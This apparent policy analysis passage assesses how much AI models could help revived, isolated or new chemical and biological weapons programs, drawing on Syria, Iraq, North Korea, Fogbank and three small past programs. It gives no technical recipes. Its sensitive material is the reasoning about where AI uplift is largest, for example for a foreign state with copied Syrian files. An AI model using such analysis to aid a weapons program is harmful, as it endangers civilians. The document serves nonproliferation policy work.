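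Other items have vanished, including 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that were gone when inspectors went to see them in January. They later saw what may have been pieces of the cylinders in a scrapyard, according to the United Nations' *Over 100 Additional Sites May Be Linked to Syria’s Chemical-Weapons Programme*.

The archive has grown quickly. UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* reports that the OPCW had collected just over 6,000 documents by January. By June, Syria's UN ambassador said that his government had handed over more than 60,000 pages (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The latest figure, about 100,000 documents, comes not from the OPCW but from Nidal Sheikhani, who directs a centre that documents chemical attacks (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*). These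 figures show only roughly how fast the archive has grown, because some count documents and others count pages. Sheikhani says the papers cover manufacture, storage and transport, the roles of staff at research centres and universities, and who ordered attacks.

Much less is known about the people who worked in the program. By March, the OPCW had interviewed 19 witnesses connected to it, according to Daily Sabah's *Syria reaffirms resolve at UN to destroy Assad-era chemical weapons*. Reuters reports that Syria detained 18 suspects earlier this year, including senior military, political and technical officials. CNA's *Syria says arrested Assad-era officer specialising in chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in July the authorities announced the arrest of a former officer who, they say, had been in charge of sarin depots and weapons manufacturing. No public figure exists for how many people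 worked in the program, so outsiders cannot tell how many remain unaccounted for.

The new government inherited the program's remains but little understanding of it. Lennie Phillips, who once led the OPCW's fact-finding team in Syria, told the Security Council in March that the government has "no institutional knowledge" of Assad's program. Syria's own delegate complained of the same problem. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff's magazine that he doubts the country will ever make a completely accurate declaration.

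The government has good reasons to keep cooperating. The OPCW's members restored Syria's treaty rights in July, and seven other countries have joined a Syrian-led group to help with the work. Nanar Hawach of the International Crisis Group describes this cooperation as "currency for sanctions relief" in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). His view implies that the policy could change if the rewards did, as any government's could. But this government came to power after a war in which its opponents used these weapons.

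Former officials are the more immediate worry. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks some may still have access to materials or information and could sell them to armed groups. She bases this on the discovery of undeclared sites, not on a known sale.

### Why a dormant program could gain the most

People who revive an old program know the work is possible, because their predecessors did it. They may also inherit records of failed attempts, which scientists seldom publish. An AI model can sort and translate these records, and find connections between papers that nobody has compared.

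Suppose the disused vaccine plant left behind forty years of logbooks. One mentions a failed batch, and a clerk's file in another building shows that the plant had changed suppliers a month earlier. Someone who read the two documents weeks apart could easily miss the connection, but a model that searched both might find it in minutes.

The time AI saves depends heavily on how many people the program has to read its documents. If each of 100,000 documents takes five minutes to read, one person would need more than four and a half years of full-time work, and ten people would need less than six months. AI would save a government with ten trusted clerks only about half a year of reading, but it could save a secret group of two people more than two years. It would also let the group avoid telling eight more people what it was doing.

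A sub-frontier model would probably be enough for this work, as with Russia's old records. Translation would matter little to Syrians reading Arabic files, but would make them far more useful to a foreign buyer.

There are good reasons to discount these gains. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI made no clear difference on a long virology task for which every participant already had the key paper. The OPCW also says that Syria's old government withheld information and tried to deceive inspectors, so some of the program's records may have been written to mislead them. A model that combined false records with true ones could produce a coherent but false account of the program.

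The OPCW's experience is a rough test of how much can be learned from an archive. Its inspectors have many thousands of documents, access to the sites and interviews with former experts, yet in May most of their questions were still unanswered. But war had forced them out of Syria for several weeks in the spring, and many of the papers had only just arrived. They also have to show that nothing is missing, which is in some ways harder than finding enough information to restart the program.

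### What the United States forgot about Fogbank

The best-known case of lost weapons knowledge involves Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in an American warhead. Production ended around 1989. Although the United States has more experience with nuclear weapons than any other country, it found that it could not readily make the material again when it decided to refurbish the warheads.

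The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency responsible for the warheads had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. The problem delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the warhead, gave its own explanation in *Fogbank* (2009), an article in its journal on nuclear weapons. Engineers built a new plant to match the old one, but its first products were not good enough. Some of the old design records were vague, and some of the new equipment was equivalent to the original but not identical. Differences that had looked trivial on paper mattered in production. The investigators also found that the old product had depended on something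 the original workers never knew was important, and that a modern improvement to the process had removed it.

An AI model might have shortened part of this delay by comparing the old and new designs line by line and listing every difference for the engineers to check. But nobody had written down the unknown requirement, so only trials and analysis of the product could reveal it. Part of the delay also came from construction, which a better reading of the records would not have sped up.

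Fogbank is an imperfect guide to a program like Syria's. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, so it had strong reasons to reproduce the old material exactly instead of accepting a substitute it could not fully test. A government that wanted a cruder weapon might accept a substitute. The United States also had only one lost material to recover, and it still had money, laboratories and a working warhead organisation. Spending a year and $69 million was manageable for a country in that position, but a program that had lost its plants and most of its staff would face many such problems at once.

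### Whether a weapon can be uninvented

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented because the knowledge of how to make them can't be erased. They agreed that documents and knowledge of the physics would survive disarmament, but argued that skills that exist only in practice would be lost if designers stopped working and trained no successors. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would then partly have to reinvent them, even with the old documents.

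Their evidence came from interviews with American weapons designers and from the history of how the bomb spread. The designers relied on computer programs that only approximated what happens in an explosion, and they needed judgment built up over years of tests to know when to trust the results. Later countries did not build their first bombs much faster than the United States had, even with a great deal of help. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies and still took about four years after the war. Britain took about five years from its decision to build a bomb, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

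The timing is weaker evidence than the interviews, because Britain and the Soviet Union had to build plants to make nuclear material, which would have taken years even if every scientist had known exactly what to do. The problem described in the interviews would remain for a new team that relied on AI. Like the designers, the team would have to know when to trust a computer's answer, but it would not have their years of tests to draw on.

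MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that weapons can be uninvented only in a qualified sense, and their argument probably applies less to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones. Much of the skill behind a chemical program is also useful in civilian industry, so it survives even if nobody makes weapons. The skills most likely to disappear are those with no peaceful use, such as filling and testing munitions.

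### What happened to Iraq's experts

Iraq is a better comparison for Syria because it had three weapons programs that stopped in the 1990s, and the people who had worked on them remained. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, examined each program in its *Comprehensive Report* (2004).

Iraq's nuclear program decayed most clearly. Saddam Hussein's government would not let its former nuclear scientists leave their jobs or the country, and in the late 1990s it raised their pay. But the Survey Group found that the "intellectual capital decayed" and that Iraq became steadily less able to restart the work. Keeping the staff together was not enough, because they no longer practised the skills the program needed.

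Iraq's chemical program lost its weapons and plants, but the Survey Group judged that the way Iraq reorganised its chemical industry in the mid-1990s preserved the knowledge needed to start again. Iraq would have had great difficulty re-establishing effective production of biological weapons, but it still had its scientists' know-how, which the Survey Group considered the biological program's most important remaining asset.

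These findings fit the idea that expertise survives if people can use it in peaceful work. Nuclear weapons scientists had few civilian projects that used the same skills, while chemists and biologists had many. The evidence is limited, because the Survey Group relied partly on captured officials who had reason to play down what they could do, and its judgments were never tested because the programs never restarted.

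Syria's expertise is more recent than Iraq's was when the Survey Group arrived, by which time Iraq's scientists had been out of practice for about twelve years. Assad's government was still in power two years ago. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that a British diplomat told the Security Council that the May discoveries disproved that government's claim to have had no active program after 2014. Some specialists may therefore remember their work well. For now, anyone who could recruit them would need AI much less than someone who had only the files. That difference will shrink as the specialists age and forget details that remain in the files.

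### Who could use what Syria left behind

The earlier calculations used an invented dormant program with its staff, archive and plant in one place. In Syria, different people hold the pieces, and some pieces may have no owner. The table gives a rough judgment of what AI could add in four cases. Only the government's case involves people known to hold such remains today.

| Who holds the remains | What they have | What they lack | What AI could add |
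|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's present government | The archive, the known sites and access to some former staff | Experts of its own, and any known wish to restart | Help with finding and destroying weapons |
| A group of former specialists | Skill and memory, perhaps some papers | Plants, suppliers and a safe place to work | Little beyond saved time |
| A foreign state with copied files | Its own chemists, plants and money | People who did the original work | Translation and interpretation, possibly a lot |
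| An armed group that finds old munitions | A few weapons or chemicals | Almost everything else | Little, because it lacks a program to improve |

The foreign state is the most worrying case for AI. A government with its own chemists and factories, but no experience of these weapons, could combine Syria's records with facilities that Syria no longer has. AI would then help the new program more than it helped Syria's dormant one. Even so, AI might not help much, since even the designers' own instructions were not enough at Stepnogorsk.

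Plants and suppliers would probably matter more than old documents to any restart inside Syria. Bombing and looting have damaged many sites, and Israel struck remaining stockpiles after Assad fell. Jeles reports that the old program also depended on networks of shell companies in several countries to buy chemicals and evade sanctions. An archive might list those companies, but an AI model could not revive them or persuade their owners to take the same risks again. A new plant would also be hard to hide while inspectors are visiting one site after another.

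AI is already useful to inspectors, who face the same piles of paper as anyone trying to restart the program. A model that links a purchase order to an unvisited building could lead them to hidden weapons. The present government and the OPCW are in the best position to benefit because they hold the largest known collection of documents. Reading it faster helps them find the remaining materials before somebody else does.

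### Keeping control of the archive

Guarding a dormant program's papers reduces what AI can add to a hostile program, because a model cannot interpret files its user does not have. Guarding them matters more now that AI can translate them, because before, an untranslated archive was almost useless to a foreign thief.

Copies of the program's records are already multiplying. In March, Syria gave the OPCW three boxes with more than 7,500 pages. The OPCW scanned them and returned the originals, so at least two sets now exist. It has also asked for copies of all archives and for information about computers and other devices found at the sites, and it shares information with a UN body that prepares cases against people accused of serious crimes in Syria. Investigators need this evidence, and destroying it would protect the people who ordered the attacks.

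Electronic copies are easy to search and steal. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's network from a car parked beside its headquarters. A similar attack today could target Syria's technical files as well as the OPCW's investigations.

The United States had captured more Iraqi papers than it could read, and in 2006 it put many of them on a public website, partly so that volunteers could help translate and analyse them. It closed the site that November after experts warned that some documents contained sensitive nuclear information, as Broad (2006) reported in The New York Times. A government with the same backlog today could have an AI model do the first reading on offline computers, and have a specialist check each document before more people see it.

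Separating the technical files from the rest would also help. Prosecutors need to know who ordered an attack, who carried it out and where the weapons came from. They rarely need every technical detail of manufacture, and courts can seal the few they do need. The archive Sheikhani describes contains both kinds of information, so somebody has to sort it before the trials begin. Syria's UN ambassador said in September that his country was preparing the first hearing, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

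Program records can also survive outside official archives. In 1991 the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried nuclear documents and parts in his Baghdad garden, where they stayed until he handed them to the Americans in 2003. A Syrian engineer could easily have a box of documents or a memory stick at home. Inspectors can find such records only if the people who hold them come forward.

### Giving former weapons scientists other work

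Former staff can supply what the papers leave out, and AI might partly fill the same gap. Western governments hoped that paying former Soviet weapons scientists would make them less tempted to sell their skills. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. Around a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. The survey measured what people said they might do, and few would have admitted to a firm plan, but it is some of the best evidence that such grants work.

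Employing these scientists elsewhere leaves a program that can no longer hire them weaker overall, even though AI then adds more to it. A large benefit from AI can therefore be a sign that other measures are succeeding.

Syria's former specialists served a program whose weapons killed civilians, and some may be guilty of serious crimes, a difficulty that mostly did not arise in the Soviet case. A chemist who expects to be arrested has good reason to hide, leave the country or look for a foreign protector. But a government that promised jobs to every former specialist would betray the victims. Phillips also thinks that former officials are unlikely to give accurate information.

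A workable policy would probably distinguish those who ordered or carried out attacks from junior technical staff who can show that they did not. According to an OPCW assessment, Syria lacks people with relevant expertise and training for safe destruction. Under close supervision, the junior staff could start helping straight away by identifying equipment, explaining obscure records and warning inspectors about dangerous sites. Paying them would give them a reason to stay in Syria and tell investigators what they know. The scheme would have to start soon, because the people with the most useful memories are also the easiest for another program to recruit now.

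## What does AI add to a new program, and is North Korea's one?

A new program has more gaps for AI to fill than an established one, but fewer people who can use the help well. North Korea's program is better described as isolated than new. The country is poor and largely cut off from foreign science, but according to the United States, it has been able to make biological weapons since at least the 1960s. An isolated program gets something different from AI than a new one does.

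### What North Korea is thought to have

The U.S. State Department says that North Korea can produce biological agents for military purposes, and that its biotechnology plants and conventional arms factories could support the work. The department is less certain about delivery, saying only that North Korea "probably is capable" of using small covert devices like those the country has used for chemical weapons. In its public findings, the department does not mention a stockpile, a field test, a unit trained to use biological weapons, or missiles or aircraft that could spread an agent over a large area.

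The department also says North Korea can edit genes, partly because the country's State Academy of Sciences has reported doing so. A state academy has good reason to exaggerate its abilities, so its report is weak evidence of what a weapons laboratory can do.

Much of the dispute among outside analysts is about how to interpret dual-use buildings. In 2015 state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a pesticide plant. The American analyst Melissa Hanham argued that the plant could also produce a biological weapons agent. North Korea denied this and invited American politicians to visit. Analysts could tell from the photographs what equipment the plant had, but not how its managers intended to use it.

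The chemical program is probably much larger. South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated the stockpile at 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes, roughly two to four times what Syria declared. Outsiders cannot check the figure because North Korea never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would require it to admit inspectors. The evidence of small-scale use is firmer. In February 2017, assassins used a nerve agent to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The United States formally blamed the North Korean government a year later.

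### Why "isolated" fits better than "new"

North Korea's chemical program meets most of the definition of an established one. Its biological program probably does too if the American assessment is right, though no public evidence shows whether North Korea has ever tested a biological weapon. The country's isolation is a separate matter because it affects what the programs can get from abroad, not what they already have.

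*Digital Architecture of Control* (Baek, 2025) reports that North Korea reserves its very limited internet access for particular users and purposes. Most people who go online use a domestic network, but the state lets some of its best students use the internet outside it. NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* reports that students from two Pyongyang universities took the top four places in a contest run by HackerEarth, an American technology company. The same article says that pupils from the special schools for gifted children go on to work in nuclear weapons, among other fields, so a biological program may have to compete for them.

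Isolation should make AI more valuable, because AI adds more when other sources of help are worse. In the trials of beginners, the people without AI could still search the internet. A biologist in Pyongyang who has no internet access can't do that, but could use a downloaded model, which works offline and contains a rough and sometimes faulty summary of a great deal of published science. The trials may therefore understate what the same model would add in North Korea.

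How much they understate it depends on whether weapons scientists are among the few people with internet access, which outsiders don't know. A government that lets students enter foreign contests can presumably give a weapons laboratory an internet connection, or have a clerk fetch the papers its scientists ask for. If so, AI would mainly save time spent fetching papers.

### What AI North Korean scientists can use

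In November 2026, North Korean state television showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom, which answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built it with a Pyongyang software company. Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026) reports that 38 North, a think tank that follows the country, analyzed the footage and thought the underlying model was more likely an American or Chinese open-weight model than one developed entirely in North Korea. The screen displays a warning not to ask about social or political matters, and other software appears to screen each question first.

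If the analysts are right, the university has a sub-frontier science assistant that no foreign company can monitor, and the government decides which questions it will answer. The footage doesn't show how many people can use the chatbot, how accurate it is, or whether anyone in a weapons institute has it.

Earlier reports are vaguer. The Korea Times (2025) described members of the same institute learning how ChatGPT works, but it was unclear whether they could use it directly. Experts quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* believe that North Korean universities use ChatGPT for research. The reporting on hackers is more concrete. Reuters' *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools For Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security firm Genians found evidence that Kimsuky, a group linked to North Korea, had set up tools for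 running AI models locally. Some people who work for the state can evidently run AI models without a foreign company's service, and they could show a laboratory how to do the same.

Computer hardware limits which models North Korea can run. The country relies on older Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm chips for military and surveillance uses of AI, according to a South Korean institute cited in NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities* (2026). 38 North's analysts also think that a lack of large data centres could keep it from deploying the most advanced models. But a weapons program needs much less hardware than a country does, because a few good machines can answer questions from a few dozen scientists without the huge data centre needed to train a leading model. The largest open-weight models need expensive machines even for that, so a North Korean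 institute may have to settle for smaller ones, which could leave it further behind the frontier than a richer country that downloads its models from the same websites.

38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found that North Korea publishes far less AI research than leading countries, although the count left out domestic journals. The gap matters little here, since running somebody else's model takes much less skill than building one.

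### What Russia is known to have shared

North Korea has become less isolated since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and began to need North Korean weapons and troops. In June 2024 the two countries signed a partnership treaty that promises joint research in fields including biology and AI. The biology research could just as well be for medicine or farming. The U.S. State Department discusses the treaty in its chapter on nuclear weapons, where it warns that nuclear cooperation could conflict with Russia's obligations. It does not allege that Russia has helped North Korea with biological weapons. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* describes the treaty right after the biological findings, which makes the two look more closely connected than they are in the department's report.

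The documented help concerns other weapons. The commander of American forces in Korea said in April 2025 that Russia was sharing more space, nuclear and missile technology, expertise and materials, according to USNI News' *Report to Congress on North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026). A few months earlier, Ukrainian officials had reported that the North Korean missiles Russia was firing at Ukraine had become far more accurate. Russia could see where each missile landed, information that no AI model could have supplied.

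North Korea also wants help with AI itself. According to The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025), the director of Kim Il Sung University's AI institute said it was sending students and researchers to Russia and other countries, but called sanctions a significant obstacle. A former South Korean diplomat pointed out that Russia has to import the high-performance chips it uses for AI. Russia is therefore a poor source of AI hardware, though it would be an excellent source of weapons specialists.

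There seems to be no public evidence of Russian chemical or biological weapons specialists working in North Korea. This is only mildly reassuring, because a few visits could pass on a lot of knowledge and would be hard to detect. If such visits happened, AI would matter less. Suppose an isolated team would need twelve months to solve a problem alone, eight with an AI model, four with a visiting specialist and three with both. AI would save the team four months without the specialist but only one month with the specialist's help, while the specialist would save it eight months without AI and five with it. On these invented figures, other governments would gain more by preventing the visit than by blocking access to the model.

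The specialist saves more time than AI because he can watch the staff at work and correct them, as the visiting team did at Stepnogorsk. AI might still make his visit more useful by teaching the staff the background first. Russia has reason to refuse to help, since it would be giving away secrets that are a crime to disclose under its own law. An isolated program that cannot count on its partner would have more use for AI.

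### Three programs that started small

The small programs of Rhodesia, South Africa and Libya are a better guide to a country starting from nothing. Rhodesia and South Africa worked on both chemical and biological weapons. The table covers only Libya's chemical program because inspectors found no evidence of a biological one.

| Program | Years | Staff | Main weakness | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
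| Rhodesia | About 1975 to 1980 | A handful | Almost no facilities of its own | White minority rule ended |
| South Africa | 1981 to the mid-1990s | Perhaps 200 | Poor management and no clear military purpose | The government closed it as apartheid ended |
| Libya | Early 1980s to 2003 | No reliable public figure | Dependence on foreign contractors | Libya gave it up in a diplomatic settlement |

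Rhodesia's program began with Robert Symington, a professor of anatomy, who recruited a few helpers. They poisoned supplies that the security forces then passed to guerrillas, probably killing hundreds of people. Cross and Carus cite the Rhodesian and South African attacks on guerrillas as examples of covert use that went undetected at the time. An AI model would have added little to the Rhodesian program, because its methods were simple and the hard part was getting the supplies to the guerrillas, which depended on the security forces' informers and agents.

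South Africa's program had far more resources. Wouter Basson, an army doctor, ran it through front companies that could hire trained scientists and buy equipment abroad. It supplied poisons for assassinations but never produced a biological weapon that an army could use in battle. Its scientists might have worked faster with a good AI model, but they already had colleagues and libraries. A model could not have given the program a clear purpose or an honest director, and it might have helped a dishonest director write more convincing reports.

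AI might have made the most difference in Libya, which bought much of its expertise from abroad. A West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, helped it build its main plant at Rabta, and a German court jailed the company's head in 1990 after its role became public. Local staff who had lost their contractors could have asked a model to explain manuals or suggest why a machine had stopped, but they would still have needed spare parts from companies that now had good reason to refuse. When Libya joined the chemical treaty in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 empty bombs. The government that replaced Gaddafi's later declared several hundred filled munitions that he had hidden. Even with these, Libya had far more bombs than it had filled, though it may not have tried to fill the rest.

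All three programs ended for political reasons, so better advice would have helped them only while they lasted. They may not be typical, however, since the public knows about them only because their governments fell or gave them up. A program that its leaders quietly abandoned after two years of failed experiments would leave much less evidence for historians, and a lack of expertise might well explain that kind of failure.

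### What a model could do for a new program

A new program's first problem is covering all the fields it needs. If a government assigns twelve scientists to the work, they can't include a specialist in every relevant kind of biology, chemistry and engineering, as well as someone who can analyse the data. A larger program would employ such people, but every extra recruit has to be found, paid and trusted with the secret. An AI model can answer questions that fall outside the twelve scientists' fields. In Anthropic's exercise on crop disease, generalists using AI planned about as well as specialists, which suggests that this help could be considerable.

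A model can also do much of the paperwork and training. It can draft budgets, purchase orders and teaching material, and recruits can ask it basic questions instead of interrupting senior colleagues' laboratory work. A team of twelve would benefit more than a team of two hundred, because it has no administrators and its few experienced people are always busy.

Judging the model's mistakes is much harder. The team has never seen the process work, so when an experiment fails, nobody can tell whether the instructions were wrong or somebody carried them out badly. A veteran would recognise the problem, but newcomers have to test both explanations, which takes time and materials. A second model trained on much the same public text may make the same errors.

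A model does not provide facilities either, and it cannot turn twelve people into a working team. Unlike a new program, the cell in Yemen that used Claude in place of programmers already had hardware and knew how to handle it.

North Korea's navy offers a loose comparison. One shipyard launched a modern destroyer, the Choe Hyon, in April 2025. A month later, another yard tried to launch its sister ship, the Kang Kon, which capsized during the ceremony and did little until a navigation test in June 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026). The country had the design, the workers and its leader's full attention, and the second yard still failed at something the first had just done. Shipbuilding is very different from biology, but a new program would have no earlier domestic success to learn from. The navy also recovered in about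 a year, so a determined government can survive an expensive failure.

Because a model helps most with planning, a new program could appear to move quickly at first. The team might finish a good study of its options in a month and then spend years trying to produce anything. AI would make it much easier to start a program but only slightly easier to finish one, which raises the question of whether more governments would start.

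### Whether AI would lead more states to start

Cross and Carus doubt that better technology by itself makes governments want biological weapons. They believe that a weapon's perceived usefulness has probably mattered most, along with institutional politics and the threats a government thinks it faces. Biological weapons have a poor military record. They also bring no prestige, because governments hide them, and they make a poor deterrent, because a government cannot openly threaten an enemy with a weapon it denies having. Britain, France and the United States gave theirs up and relied on nuclear weapons. The uncontrolled spread of COVID-19 has probably given leaders another reason to avoid contagious agents.

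Cross and Carus also doubt that governments start programs because they fear a rival's. For the past decade Russia has accused the United States and others of having biological weapons programs, and no country is known to have started one in response. But this is a weak test, because few people outside Russia and its allies seem to have believed the accusations, as Cross and Carus acknowledge. Governments might be more afraid of a program they believed was real.

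North Korea only partly fits their argument. If the American assessment is right, the country kept its biological program after acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas the three Western powers dropped theirs. Cross and Carus can explain this. They allow that biological weapons may complement nuclear ones, and they attribute North Korea's program mainly to internal politics and its leaders' sense of threat, neither of which has much to do with technology.

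Other analysts expect advances in biology and AI to make the weapons more attractive by making them easier to acquire and more effective. Cross and Carus believe that usefulness drives a state's decision to pursue the weapons, so by their own reasoning, a technology that made the weapons much more useful would affect that decision. Their evidence that programs became rarer while biology advanced shows only that past advances did not do this. The Cold War also ended and several governments with programs fell during those decades, so the evidence cannot show what technology would have done by itself.

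A simple calculation separates the two effects. Suppose a government starts a program only if its expected net value, N, is above zero:

N = pV − C − E

Here p is the chance of getting a working weapon, V is what the weapon would be worth to the government, C is the cost of the program, and E is the expected political damage if other countries find out. The units and figures are invented. AI raises p and lowers C in both cases below.

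| Invented government's aim | V | E | N without AI | N with AI | N if the weapon were free and certain to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on large areas | 20 | 30 | 0.1 × 20 − 20 − 30 = −48 | 0.2 × 20 − 15 − 30 = −41 | 20 − 30 = −10 |
| Assassination | 50 | 22 | 0.5 × 50 − 5 − 22 = −2 | 0.6 × 50 − 4 − 22 = 4 | 50 − 22 = 28 |

AI doubles the first government's chance of success and cuts its costs by a quarter, but the program still isn't worth starting. The government has so little use for the weapon that this would be true even if the weapon were free and certain to work. With the chance of success that AI provides, V would have to rise from 20 to more than 225 to make the program worthwhile. AI helps the second government less, but that government decides to start a program because it was already close to doing so.

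So Cross and Carus could be right about large military programs even if AI improves a great deal, and the opposing view could still be right about small ones. Cross and Carus themselves make an exception for assassinations and small-scale operations. AI's effect then depends on how many governments are already nearly persuaded to start a program. The low number of known programs suggests that few are, but small covert programs are the kind most likely to be missing from the count. Cross and Carus note that the known covert attacks mostly came to light through disclosures years later, so if AI were already leading more security services to start programs, the public would probably not know yet.

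Cost may also matter more to some governments than to others. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) argues that the North Korean government has historically sought tools with a disproportionate impact for their cost. A cheaper biological weapon would fit that preference. But North Korea is already on the American list, so its case can't show whether a lower cost would persuade a country without a program to start one.

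AI could also influence the decision by changing what leaders believe. Enthusiastic scientific advisers pushed for several earlier programs, and such an adviser can now use AI to produce a detailed proposal in an afternoon, with a budget and answers to likely objections. A minister with no scientific training may take the proposal's polish as a sign that the plan would work. The minister would then overestimate p and V and might approve a program that AI had done little to make feasible. An official who opposed the plan could use the same model to write the case against it, and most of the history of these weapons would support that case.
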